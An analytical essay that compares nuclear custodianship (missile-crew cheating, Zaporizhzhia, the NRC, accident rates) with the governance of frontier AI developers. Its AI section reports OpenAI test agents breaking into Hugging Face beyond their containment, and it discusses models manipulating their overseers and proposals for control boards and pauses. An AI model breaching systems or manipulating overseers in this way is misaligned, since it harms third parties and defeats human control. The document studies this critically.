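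In the US Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson explained how investigators discovered that missile officers were cheating on tests. While looking into drug use by several officers, they found test material on the phones of three of them who worked with missiles. Four officers were at the centre of a ring that shared answers by text message and photograph, possibly from as early as November 2011. The Air Force removed nine commanders and the head of the missile wing resigned, though none of them had taken part in the cheating. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) reported that the inquiry had substantiated allegations against 79 officers and that the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, had ordered two wider reviews of the nuclear forces.

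The pass mark was 90 percent, and Wilson said none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. They wanted 100 percent because commanders put so much weight on the scores, sometimes using them alone to decide promotions. Officers also believed that any error might end their careers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, Air Force investigators found that leaders had pressed for high scores while tacitly condoning rule-breaking.

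Wilson said that this emphasis on perfection had kept crews from identifying and correcting their weaknesses. Constant testing can therefore make people less vigilant by rewarding them for hiding what they don't know. INPO keeps its grades confidential partly to avoid this. Weinberg wanted managers to regard reactor operators as an elite, and an elite may find it especially hard to admit mistakes.

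A reporter asked how the Air Force knew that officers at other missile bases had not cheated. Wilson replied that he had asked every crew member for "potentially disqualifying information" and that the evidence had not led beyond Malmstrom. This reassurance is weak because it relied largely on officers reporting themselves in a service where they feared that one error could end their careers.

Abrams (1986) reported in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* that the armed forces had removed 1,400 people from nuclear weapons work in the previous year for drug or alcohol abuse. For three months, a company commander at one army missile site ignored a request for a drug detection programme because he doubted he could replace the staff he would lose. Abrams also described missile crews spending up to a year of a four-year tour in underground bunkers with very little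 to do. Weinberg had noticed the same boredom in reactor control rooms.

Classroom cheating is only indirect evidence about the safety of the weapons, and Wilson insisted that it had never put them at risk. More direct evidence comes from August 2007, when crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours. But no American weapon has ever caused an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion, and that was the achievement Weinberg had in mind. Safety devices and duplicate checks seem to have made up for many human lapses.

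### Zaporizhzhia under occupation

The Zaporizhzhia plant in south-eastern Ukraine has six reactors, the first of which started in 1984. The Soviet Union owned the plant until 1991, Ukraine owned it after that, and Russian troops seized it on 4 March 2022. Three states have therefore controlled it within 38 years, roughly the working life of one engineer.

During the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant, a projectile hit a training building and started a fire, but the World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine* says that essential equipment was not damaged. Russian forces also held the Chernobyl site for five weeks, and staff there could not change shifts for many days. Ukraine told the IAEA that the workers at Zaporizhzhia were "working under unbelievable pressure".

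Russia brought staff from its own nuclear company, Rosatom, to the Zaporizhzhia plant. It then shut out employees of Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that legally owns the plant (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Bars Ukrainian Operators From Zaporizhzhia*). The US Department of Energy (2024) warned that nearby fighting and armed oversight had badly damaged the plant's safety culture. It also warned that Russian operators would have to learn an unfamiliar plant, because Ukraine had modified the reactors since 1991, especially their safety systems.

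The number of competent staff left at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant is hard to establish. Energoatom said in February 2026 that only 22 of 159 licensed specialists remained, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators*. Two months later Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the plant had enough staff for reactors that were shut down and cold. Both may be right, since Energoatom was counting people qualified to run the reactors and Grossi was describing a plant that produces no electricity. The Kyiv Independent also reported findings by the Ukrainian group Truth Hounds that at least 78 power plant workers had been illegally detained and abused.

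Before the war, the Zaporizhzhia plant had ten high-voltage lines to the grid, according to the IAEA. By 2026 it often depended on one. In the IAEA's *Update 348* (2026), Grossi reported that the plant had lost all outside power for the fifteenth time on 26 April, the fortieth anniversary of the Chernobyl accident. Later that year, Anews' *IAEA seeks 9th local ceasefire at Ukraines Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026) put the count at 28 and reported that the agency was trying to arrange its ninth local ceasefire so that crews could repair a line. Diesel generators powered the plant each time, including during a month-long outage in autumn 2025.

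No large release of radioactivity had followed, partly because all six reactors had been shut down since 2022. Their decay heat had fallen to a small fraction of its earlier level, so the staff would have had much more time to respond to a failure than the crew at Fukushima had. International custodians also helped. IAEA experts have lived at the plant since September 2022 and negotiated the repairs, though they cannot order either army to stop shooting. Weinberg wanted a similar arrangement, with resident international experts, for his permanent sites.

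So far, people have kept guarding the plant through an invasion, but the institution that used to do so has lost control of it. This is mildly encouraging for Weinberg, whose demand for longevity could not be met if every war caused a meltdown. But it is a single case, and both sides had strong reasons to avoid contaminating territory they wanted. The IAEA's *Update 275* (2025) also described a drone strike at Chernobyl that set fire to the building over the destroyed reactor. Engineers had designed the building to last a century, and it had been in place for less than a decade.

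### Germany after its last reactor

Germany's exit from nuclear power was a political decision. Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the country's reactors in 2010, then reversed the extension within months of the Fukushima accident. Utilities shut the last three reactors on 15 April 2023, a little over sixty years after the country began using nuclear electricity.

The shutdown removed the danger of a core accident but not the need to look after the fuel. Some 1,900 large casks of spent fuel and other high-level waste will have to stay in above-ground stores until Germany has a repository. A 2013 law set a target of choosing a site by 2031, but in 2022 the company in charge of the search said it would take until at least 2046. The licences for the stores begin to expire in 2034. Dismantling each plant takes well over a decade and requires people who understand radioactivity, but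 students have little reason to enter the field.

German utilities paid about €24 billion into a public fund in 2017, and in return the state took over responsibility for storing and burying their nuclear waste. This is good evidence that custodians can be replaced. It also supports Kneese's warning about irreversibility, because the existing waste would still need custody even if later voters ended nuclear power.

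### Washington and the regulator

Weinberg wanted society as a whole to be vigilant, and a democratic society acts mainly through politicians, who may decide that a regulator is too cautious. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC. His order said that only two of the reactors the agency had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. It gave the agency no more than 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and required it to rewrite its rules by November 2026. It also called for staff cuts and reduced the role of the outside safety panel to the legal minimum. This was the panel whose reservations the AEC had overridden in 1956.

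There was a real case for reform. Congress had already told the NRC, in a bipartisan 2024 law, to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily, and slow regulation does harm if the alternative to a reactor is a coal plant. The order went further and told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, however small. Weinberg had used the effects of low doses as an example of a trans-scientific question, so politicians have a legitimate say in how cautious to be. They should admit that this is a choice about caution, but the order presented it as a correction of bad science.

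Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a specific reason. Presidents had traditionally let commissioners serve out their terms. By the end of that summer, nearly 200 employees had left the agency. A companion order also let the Department of Energy authorise some test reactors outside the NRC's licensing process, so for those reactors one agency would again handle both promotion and safety.

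In March 2026 the NRC approved construction of a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming after a review that took much less time than planned. The review may have been quick because it was efficient. No accident has followed the president's order, but it is too soon to conclude much from that. Soviet designers ignored the fault in their control rods for three years before the Chernobyl accident, and TEPCO and NISA ignored the tsunami risk for at least five years before Fukushima. The order does show that a president can change the people and the rules at a regulator within months. Reactors run for sixty years or more, so any plan that relies on a strong regulator, as INPO's success partly does, also needs every later government not to weaken it.

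### The accident rate and coal

The accident record gives the best idea of how often custodians fail. In 20,000 reactor-years of operation, five large power reactors have lost their cores in three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one reactor every 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident about every 6,700. The accident rate is fairer to the operators, because a single tsunami disabled the three reactors lost at Fukushima. Counting three smaller partial meltdowns, one at the Lake Erie breeder reactor in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France, would raise the total to six accidents, or about one every 3,300 reactor-years.

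Weinberg used Rasmussen's estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, and he hoped that reactors would become safer still. At that rate, the world should have had about one accident by now, but it has had three. The chance of three or more would be about 8 percent, so the record is disappointing but does not rule out the estimate. With three accidents, the plausible rate is between about one in 2,300 reactor-years and one in 32,000. Only one of the three has happened since 1986, in some 16,000 reactor-years, which may mean that reactors have become safer.

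At the observed rate of one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, the world's 440 or so reactors would have an accident about every fifteen years. The 10,000 reactors in the future Weinberg wanted would have three every two years, which is far too many. He expected each accident to frighten people everywhere, and Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in Japan suggests that he was right.

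Nuclear power looks much safer when compared with coal. A commonly used estimate for coal is about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), mostly from air pollution. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl run from about 4,000 among the most exposed groups to 60,000 across Europe. Reactors have generated more than 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even the highest figure comes to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly a fortieth of the rate for coal. If better filters cut coal's death rate by nine-tenths, it would still be about four times that highest figure for nuclear power.

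These figures strongly support Weinberg's claim that nuclear power does less damage than coal, and the accidents don't disprove it. But deaths are only part of the harm. The Fukushima accident forced about 150,000 people from their homes, and the National Diet of Japan reported that it may have contaminated 1,800 square kilometres. The figures also exclude any future harm from buried waste. And coal is no longer the only alternative, since solar and wind power have death rates about as low as nuclear power's.

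### Police and plutonium

Ayres and other critics had forecast that a plutonium economy would bring vetting, informers and mass searches, but that economy never arrived. American companies did not recycle plutonium on a commercial scale, and Congress stopped paying for the planned Clinch River breeder in 1983. France closed its large breeder, Superphénix, in the late 1990s. Japan's Monju reactor leaked sodium in 1995, hardly ran again and closed for good in 2016. Most of the large fast reactors that have run in the past decade are in Russia and China, where it would be very hard to tell how much plutonium had added to state surveillance.

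The critics' forecasts have been neither confirmed nor refuted, because the conditions for testing them did not exist. Civil liberties in the United States survived a hundred reactors that burned uranium, but that is very little evidence of whether they would survive a thousand that breed plutonium.

France is the closest thing to a test in a democracy. Its industry separates around ten tonnes of plutonium a year on the Channel coast and sends it by road to a fuel factory in the south. Armed police protect the shipments, officials vet the workers, and since 2015 trespassing at a nuclear site has been a specific crime. France has had no mass searches or martial law, but it has also had no known theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium, the event that was supposed to trigger such measures.

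The milder forecasts were more accurate. In 1976, when most British police were unarmed, Britain gave the police who guard its nuclear sites special powers to carry guns. It still has a separate force of more than 1,500 officers for the job. In West Germany, intelligence officers bugged the home of Klaus Traube, a manager in the breeder programme, because they wrongly suspected him of links with terrorists. *Der Spiegel* exposed the bugging in 1977, before the country had finished building its breeder, which it never put into operation.

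In 2013 police in Watertown, Massachusetts, searched homes street by street for one of the Boston Marathon bombers, a teenager who had used homemade explosives, while officials told people across the area to stay indoors. It is hard to believe they would do less to find a stolen nuclear bomb, so the forecast about emergency searches looks sound, although no case involving plutonium has tested it. The larger growth in American surveillance after 2001 followed an attack with hijacked airliners and would probably have happened without any nuclear industry.

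The test may still come, because in 2025 the US government began offering nearly 20 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium to companies that want to make reactor fuel from it. That is only about one percent of what companies once expected to recover by 2000, but private firms would again have to vet the workers who handled it and guard the trucks that carried it.

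## The argument applied to developers of advanced AI, 2023–2026

The US government held all the country's plutonium before any private company did, but private companies have led the development of advanced artificial intelligence. A few of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable systems, known as frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that such models could help attackers break into computers or make biological weapons, or could escape human control. They have also argued, in different ways, that careful developers should stay at the frontier or choose who gets the most dangerous features.

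### Priests and bargains in writing about AI

Several writers have called AI developers a priesthood, though they don't seem to have taken the idea from Weinberg. *AI Priesthood vs AI Pluralism* (ashioyajotham, 2026), a personal blog post, applies the label to Anthropic. It distinguishes builders, who learn about a technology by releasing it, from priests, who claim special authority to interpret and guard it. You On AI Field Guide's *The Priesthood Model* describes Edo Segal's more hopeful use of the word to mean people who understand AI deeply and govern it as stewards. It also gives an objection, drawn from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, that this hope is "structurally naive". *ASI as the New God* (2024) predicts a "technocratic theocracy" in which experts mediate between the public and a superintelligent machine. The phrase "Faustian bargain" also appears, but RealClearReligion's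 *A Faustian Bargain* (2025), for example, uses it in a religious sense.

The writers who come closest to Weinberg draw on his critic Langdon Winner. Orange Pill Wiki's *The Priesthood Against Democracy* applies Winner's criticism of nuclear engineers to AI, and argues that an engineer can sincerely believe a technology serves the public while his career shapes that belief. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick, a lawyer for people suing AI companies, uses Winner to argue that AI could gradually weaken liberal democracy even if it works as intended, because it will concentrate capital.

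Nobody appears to have tested the developers' claims against Weinberg's premises, so there is no specialist literature to check the comparison against. It deserves more caution than the history of reactors does.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorted them by subject: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Most concern bombs, treaties or the IAEA, and Weinberg doesn't come up. The works on domestic safety rules, a fairly new group, are the closest to his subject. Their recommendations include an outside regulator with its own technical experts, compulsory reporting of accidents and near-misses, and a requirement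 that developers show in advance that a risk is below a set threshold.

Hatz lists several differences that limit the comparison. AI is software, which is harder for inspectors to find and measure than uranium. It changes much faster, private companies dominate it, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced wide agreement about the danger. Nuclear history also happened only once, so nobody can check what a different policy would have done. She still thinks the comparison is worth making, partly because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That is right, but it means nuclear precedents are more useful for identifying questions about AI than for answering them.

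One of her examples is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for an international body to control dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the studies, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Rivals may likewise see any offer to guard a technology for everyone else as a plan to keep the lead, even if the offer is sincere.

### Anthropic's bet

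Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company says that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls its decision to build it anyway "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it's better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. In 2023 it added that some safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need to work with such models.

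Anthropic claims that the world is safer with a company like it at the frontier than without one, which is a weaker claim than that only Anthropic can keep AI safe. The best evidence for its claim is that a leading company can influence the others. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its safeguards to the capabilities of its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months. A company that had refused to build frontier models would probably have had less influence on them.

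The claim depends on how much the extra company speeds everyone up. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first firm to build some very powerful system determines the outcome, and that without the careful firm the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If the careful firm joins, has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, and would run only a 4 percent risk if it did, the overall risk falls to 8 percent. But if its presence makes all the firms hurry, and this raises every firm's risk by a quarter, the overall risk returns to 10 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and in which spending on safety can even increase risk because developers release immature systems sooner.

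Anthropic has also changed its position on when it would pause. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that an early version of its policy implied a commitment to pause if its models became too capable for it to show they were safe. A later version let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

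The argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone might just let less careful companies take the lead. That follows from Anthropic's original reasoning, which is uncomfortable because a company that thinks its presence makes the world safer will find a reason to continue in almost any situation, even when its own safeguards are inadequate. Lovins made a similar complaint about reactors, that the cost of stopping was a reason not to shut down a plant that looked unsafe.

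### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In September OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this level, the first of its models to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

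OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but at first limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a few testers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend access for defensive work.

There is a good case for this decision. A tool that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, but repairs take time. If defenders get the tool some months earlier, they can fix many of the flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Releasing it to everyone at once would remove that advantage. Keeping it from hospitals and power companies altogether would be hard to defend, so somebody has to decide who gets it early.

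OpenAI has a commercial interest in that decision because it sells the product. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A company in that position may be right about the danger and still favour large customers over a small country's water authority. Anthropic had similarly offered a model called Claude Mythos that spring to about 40 selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. UnHerd (2026) reported that a few unauthorised users had gained access within hours.

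Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, discusses a parallel from a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson. Wilson describes how Cold War arms experts at universities and think tanks gained money and influence under a doctrine he calls "development without deployment", which funded weapons research. A company that develops a dangerous capability and then carefully restricts it could benefit in the same way. This possible benefit doesn't make the danger less real, but it is a reason to want someone outside the company to check it.

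### A hazard that people can copy

Weinberg's first premise was that fission creates hazards that last a very long time. A reactor core stays in one place and becomes less radioactive every day after shutdown. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which do not decay. Anyone who obtains the file and has enough computing power can run the model. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft as it might with plutonium.

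AI has a great advantage over spent fuel because its owner can delete it. A company holding the only copy of a dangerous model could end the hazard in minutes, but nobody could once other people had copies. A model burdens later generations mainly if somebody publishes it or lets it get out, whereas waste burdens them even if its guardians do everything right.

For this reason, an AI custodian's security depends partly on that of other custodians. Suppose five companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is about 23 percent in the first year and about 72 percent over five years. One excellent custodian improves these figures only slightly. Hatz cites a study by Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies had got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that even with protection as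 good as that at Los Alamos, rival AI teams would stay close behind.

Some researchers would therefore guard the computer chips instead, because chips are physical and come from few suppliers. Hatz reports that they think chips could play the role that enriched uranium and plutonium play in nuclear treaties. But chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. Controlling the chips used for training is also much less useful once a developer has published its weights.

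The timescales also differ greatly. Weinberg had to worry about 200,000 years. If a rival will match Astra in six months, OpenAI's restrictions give defenders about six months to repair software, and they help only if defenders use that time. The case for letting OpenAI choose who uses Astra's cyber tools therefore weakens as competitors catch up, and it does not support a permanent role for the company.

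### Whether anyone knows how to control it

Weinberg's second premise is that no device removes the hazard. For AI, the equivalent device would be a reliable technique for alignment, the researchers' term for making a system do what people intend. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic as saying that alignment could be anything "from very easy to impossible".

A developer's claim to be indispensable is weak if alignment is either easy or impossible. If it is easy, other developers can copy the technique and there is little need for exceptional custodians, much as passive safety in reactors reduces the need for exceptional operators. If it is impossible, no company can build the system safely and nobody should build it. Special custodians matter most if alignment can be solved, but only by people who take unusual care. That may well be the case, but a developer would have to show it.

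Weinberg's third premise, that skilled people can contain the hazard, rested on thirty years of experience with reactors. AI developers have much less experience, and their newest models are unlike the ones they learned on. AI also has no agreed equivalent of the reactor-year, so no one can calculate accident rates and compare companies.

If AI systems can do much of the technical work of testing and monitoring other AI systems, a regulator could use them to check a company without first hiring hundreds of its engineers. That would help with the problem at Fukushima, where the regulators knew less than the utility they regulated.

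But custodians who rely on a model to understand the model may stop noticing when it misleads them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the person with authority to pause training should have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people, a risk that reactor operators never faced from a reactor. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter organised by employees of frontier AI companies. According to Scott (2026), the signatories warned that the companies may be close to automating AI research, which could outrun society's ability to understand or control the results.

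### The break-in at Hugging Face

That same month, OpenAI was running a hacking test on AI agents, which are models that can take actions on computers. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in was the clearest test so far of whether a leading developer can contain its own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried it out.

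OpenAI learned of its accident after the victim had made it public, and that delay is worse than the escape itself. Experiments go wrong in every field, but a custodian is supposed to know what the thing it holds is doing. The operators at Three Mile Island also failed to do this when they misread their instruments for more than two hours.

OpenAI responded by pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each remaining kind of work separately. It said the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also let outside researchers investigate, which is considerably more than TEPCO or the Soviet designers did voluntarily. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

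In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport called OpenAI's behaviour negligent and compared it to putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will last long enough to win a navigation contest. He thinks the company was desperate to do well on a test it considered a milestone. That claim relies on private sources, but his comparison doesn't depend on it, because a company that tests whether a system can break into computers has to assume that the system might succeed.

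The incident is evidence against the idea that technical skill alone makes a safe custodian, since OpenAI had as much technical skill as anyone. But one incident can't show that OpenAI is worse than other companies, or that AI developers in general are careless.

### Slow institutions and an open bargain

Weinberg's fourth premise was that society needs institutions able to supply vigilant people for as long as the hazard lasts, and he worried that institutions would not last that long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries instead that they will move too slowly. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares governments to Treebeard, the wise talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, AI models had gone from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at leading companies.

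The companies' ability to act quickly is not enough reason to leave the governance of AI to them. They can also make mistakes quickly, and slower procedures sometimes uncover problems that experts have missed, such as the drill holes that the Kansas geologists found at Lyons. The companies are also partly responsible for the lack of time, since they set the pace of development.

The last premise was that the energy was worth the lasting vigilance it required. Weinberg, unlike Kneese, treated that bargain as already made. AI developers have already made much of theirs, since hundreds of millions of people use their products and other companies have published models that nobody can recall. The bargain over much more powerful systems is still open because nobody has released them.

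In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei doubts that human institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive, much as Weinberg asked whether mankind was prepared for permanent vigilance. But Weinberg was addressing a society that could refuse nuclear power. Amodei calls the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable", and if it is inevitable, the public can only choose its custodians. Anthropic's case for existing also depends on this premise. Yet whether AI comes "regardless" depends on a handful of companies and governments, including Anthropic. If all of them continue because they expect the others to, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would be useless.

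Critics have questioned whether AI companies have the public's consent. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses the companies of praising democracy while deploying dangerous technology without the people's agreement. *Lecture I* (2024) asks on what basis AI labs "consider themselves democratically authorised" to pursue a disruptive technology, and whether democratic societies want such systems at all. When an interviewer asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Deeply Uncomfortable' With Unelected Tech Elites Shaping AI*.

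### What the developers are defending

As with reactors, the need for guarding is easier to defend than a special profession of guardians or those who now do the job. Somebody should test models for dangerous abilities, protect their weights and monitor their behaviour. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) opposes central control but accepts that more capable systems could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. He objects that a few private companies are ending up with the power to decide who can work at the frontier, and he wants a well-funded research commons that could compete with them.

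In AI, a profession is only starting to form. Evaluators at independent organisations such as METR test models for dangerous capabilities, but they have no equivalent of reactor operators' licences or INPO's peer inspections. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits frontier companies with building more safety measures than any law required, but notes that they define safety, judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results. It also notes that their policies share no common threshold for a dangerous capability.

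The incumbents' position is harder to justify. Taken literally, Anthropic's argument supports having careful companies at the frontier, whichever companies those are. But only a few organisations can afford to train frontier models, so the argument easily becomes a defence of the companies already there.

Regulation can entrench incumbents too, if only large companies can afford to comply. Amodei answers that the state laws his company supported spare small developers. Some or all of the duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. But Lawfare reports that startups dispute that the exemptions free them from extra costs. The New Republic is more suspicious, noting that Amodei published his preferred rules when Anthropic was nearing a $1 trillion valuation before going public. A rule that suits the company proposing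 it can still be good, so its merits have to be judged separately.

### Choosing and removing the custodians

Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to counter the influence of its shareholders. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove some of its directors, eventually a majority. This is a real constraint, because most companies answer only to investors. But the trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The public has no part in either process. Like Sebeok's atomic priesthood, the Trust selects its own members, but it operates openly and is supposed to restrain the experts.

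Hastings-Woodhouse considers a different arrangement, in which the US government runs a single project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. She takes no position on whether this would be wise, but she proposes that a civilian board of technical experts oversee it. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or forbid the training of larger models and their use inside the project. Before each major step, the engineers would have to present evidence that it was safe, and the board would need more than a simple majority to let them continue. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, but longer pauses would need approval from higher up.

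She models appointments to her board on those to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of the American weapons plants. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. Unlike the Safety Board, her board could give binding orders.

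She acknowledges that choosing the experts would be harder than in the nuclear case, since people disagree about what counts as expertise in AI risk. She recommends assessing candidates on their understanding of catastrophic risks in particular. She also cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of these risks, and those who had were more worried. Her criterion would therefore tend to select people who already think the danger is large. That might be correct, since people who understand a danger are better placed to manage it. But the board could also mistake its members' shared beliefs for knowledge, so it would need some qualified sceptics.

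Her board would decide only whether a step was technically safe and leave strategy to others, which would limit its power. She admits that the line between safety and strategy is not clear, because fear of a foreign rival could affect how much risk the members accept. She says less about removing members than about appointing them. The NRC, another of her models, has a similar appointment process, which did not protect Christopher Hanson from dismissal in 2025. A president would have an obvious reason to dismiss board members who could stop a project the administration wanted.

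Governments have shown that they can act quickly against an AI company. pastormiles writes in *What Dario Wanted*, an opinion newsletter, that in June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to make Anthropic withdraw two leading models three days after their release. The order covered foreign nationals, but the company couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it had to shut everyone out for eighteen days. The government acted faster and much less carefully than the NRC did when it closed Peach Bottom, and it held no hearing beforehand.

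A government can also punish a custodian for refusing to do something. In February 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* covers the dispute. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, a16z, a large technology investor, uses the comparison with nuclear weapons to argue that the state, not the maker, should decide on such uses. The principle has some merit, since nobody would let a bomb manufacturer choose the targets. But civilian control assumes that the government accepts legal limits, and Ayres feared that officials guarding a dangerous material would find reasons to watch everybody. A company's refusal can be a useful check even if the company has no right to make the final decision.

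Amodei has asked for something closer to ordinary regulation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified third parties to test frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, a government agency modelled on the American aviation regulator could block or withdraw a model. Anthropic had already backed transparency bills in several states, including SB 315 in Illinois, but he said these were no longer enough. Wagman (2026) reports in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone* that Christopher Olah, one of the company's founders, conceded that AI companies work under "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing".

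These proposals are the opposite of an indispensability claim, and they would answer much of the criticism if they became law. But testers would have a reason to be lenient if the developer picked and paid them. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at American nuclear plants, and an AI agency could do the same at the largest laboratories, where the riskiest work often happens before any model reaches the public.

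### Four tests for an indispensability claim

The nuclear disputes suggest what a custodian should have to show before anyone accepts that a technology is safest in its hands.

Public consent comes first, because without it the custodians have appointed themselves. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objects that "benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship". For the public to consent, a body that voters can remove must decide openly, while refusal is still practical, whether the activity may go on and under what limits. This doesn't require a referendum on every new model. Developers could fairly say that legislatures have had years to pass such laws and have done little, but inaction is weak evidence of agreement, particularly when companies have lobbied over what the laws should say.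 And no national law can give the consent of people in other countries, who would share many of the risks.

Outside checking means that somebody with the necessary skill, full access and no financial dependence on the company can look for problems and publish what they find. OpenAI partly met this standard, but only after the Hugging Face break-in had done its harm. A reasonable minimum would be for outsiders to see dangerous test results before a release, and for the company to have no veto over their conclusions. Some technical details would have to stay secret because publishing a method of attack helps attackers, but that is no reason to hide the fact that a model failed a test.

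To test whether a frontier AI developer is replaceable, one can ask what would happen if it went bankrupt or the government removed its leaders. Weinberg raised the same problem in 1979 for the owner of a damaged reactor. Somebody would have to secure the developer's model weights, keep the monitoring running and decide whether to delete the models. If only current employees know how, the company is indispensable for now, but only because it failed to write down its procedures or train outsiders. A regulator should treat this as a fault to correct. Being replaceable does not guarantee safety, because the replacement may be worse.

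The remaining test is whether society can still abandon the technology. Austria could abandon Zwentendorf because the reactor had never run. Butterick cites an estimate that companies will spend $700 billion on AI in 2026, and every data centre and business that depends on the models makes it more expensive to stop. The Bulletin article describes a smaller obstacle: people can't take the history and corrections they have built up with one company's system to a competitor. Developers could make leaving easier by letting customers move this material. They could also say in advance what evidence would make them stop, and give someone else the power to enforce that commitment. Anthropic's policy once contained a promise to pause, which only Anthropic could enforce. Since February 2026, whether it pauses has depended partly on how close its competitors are.
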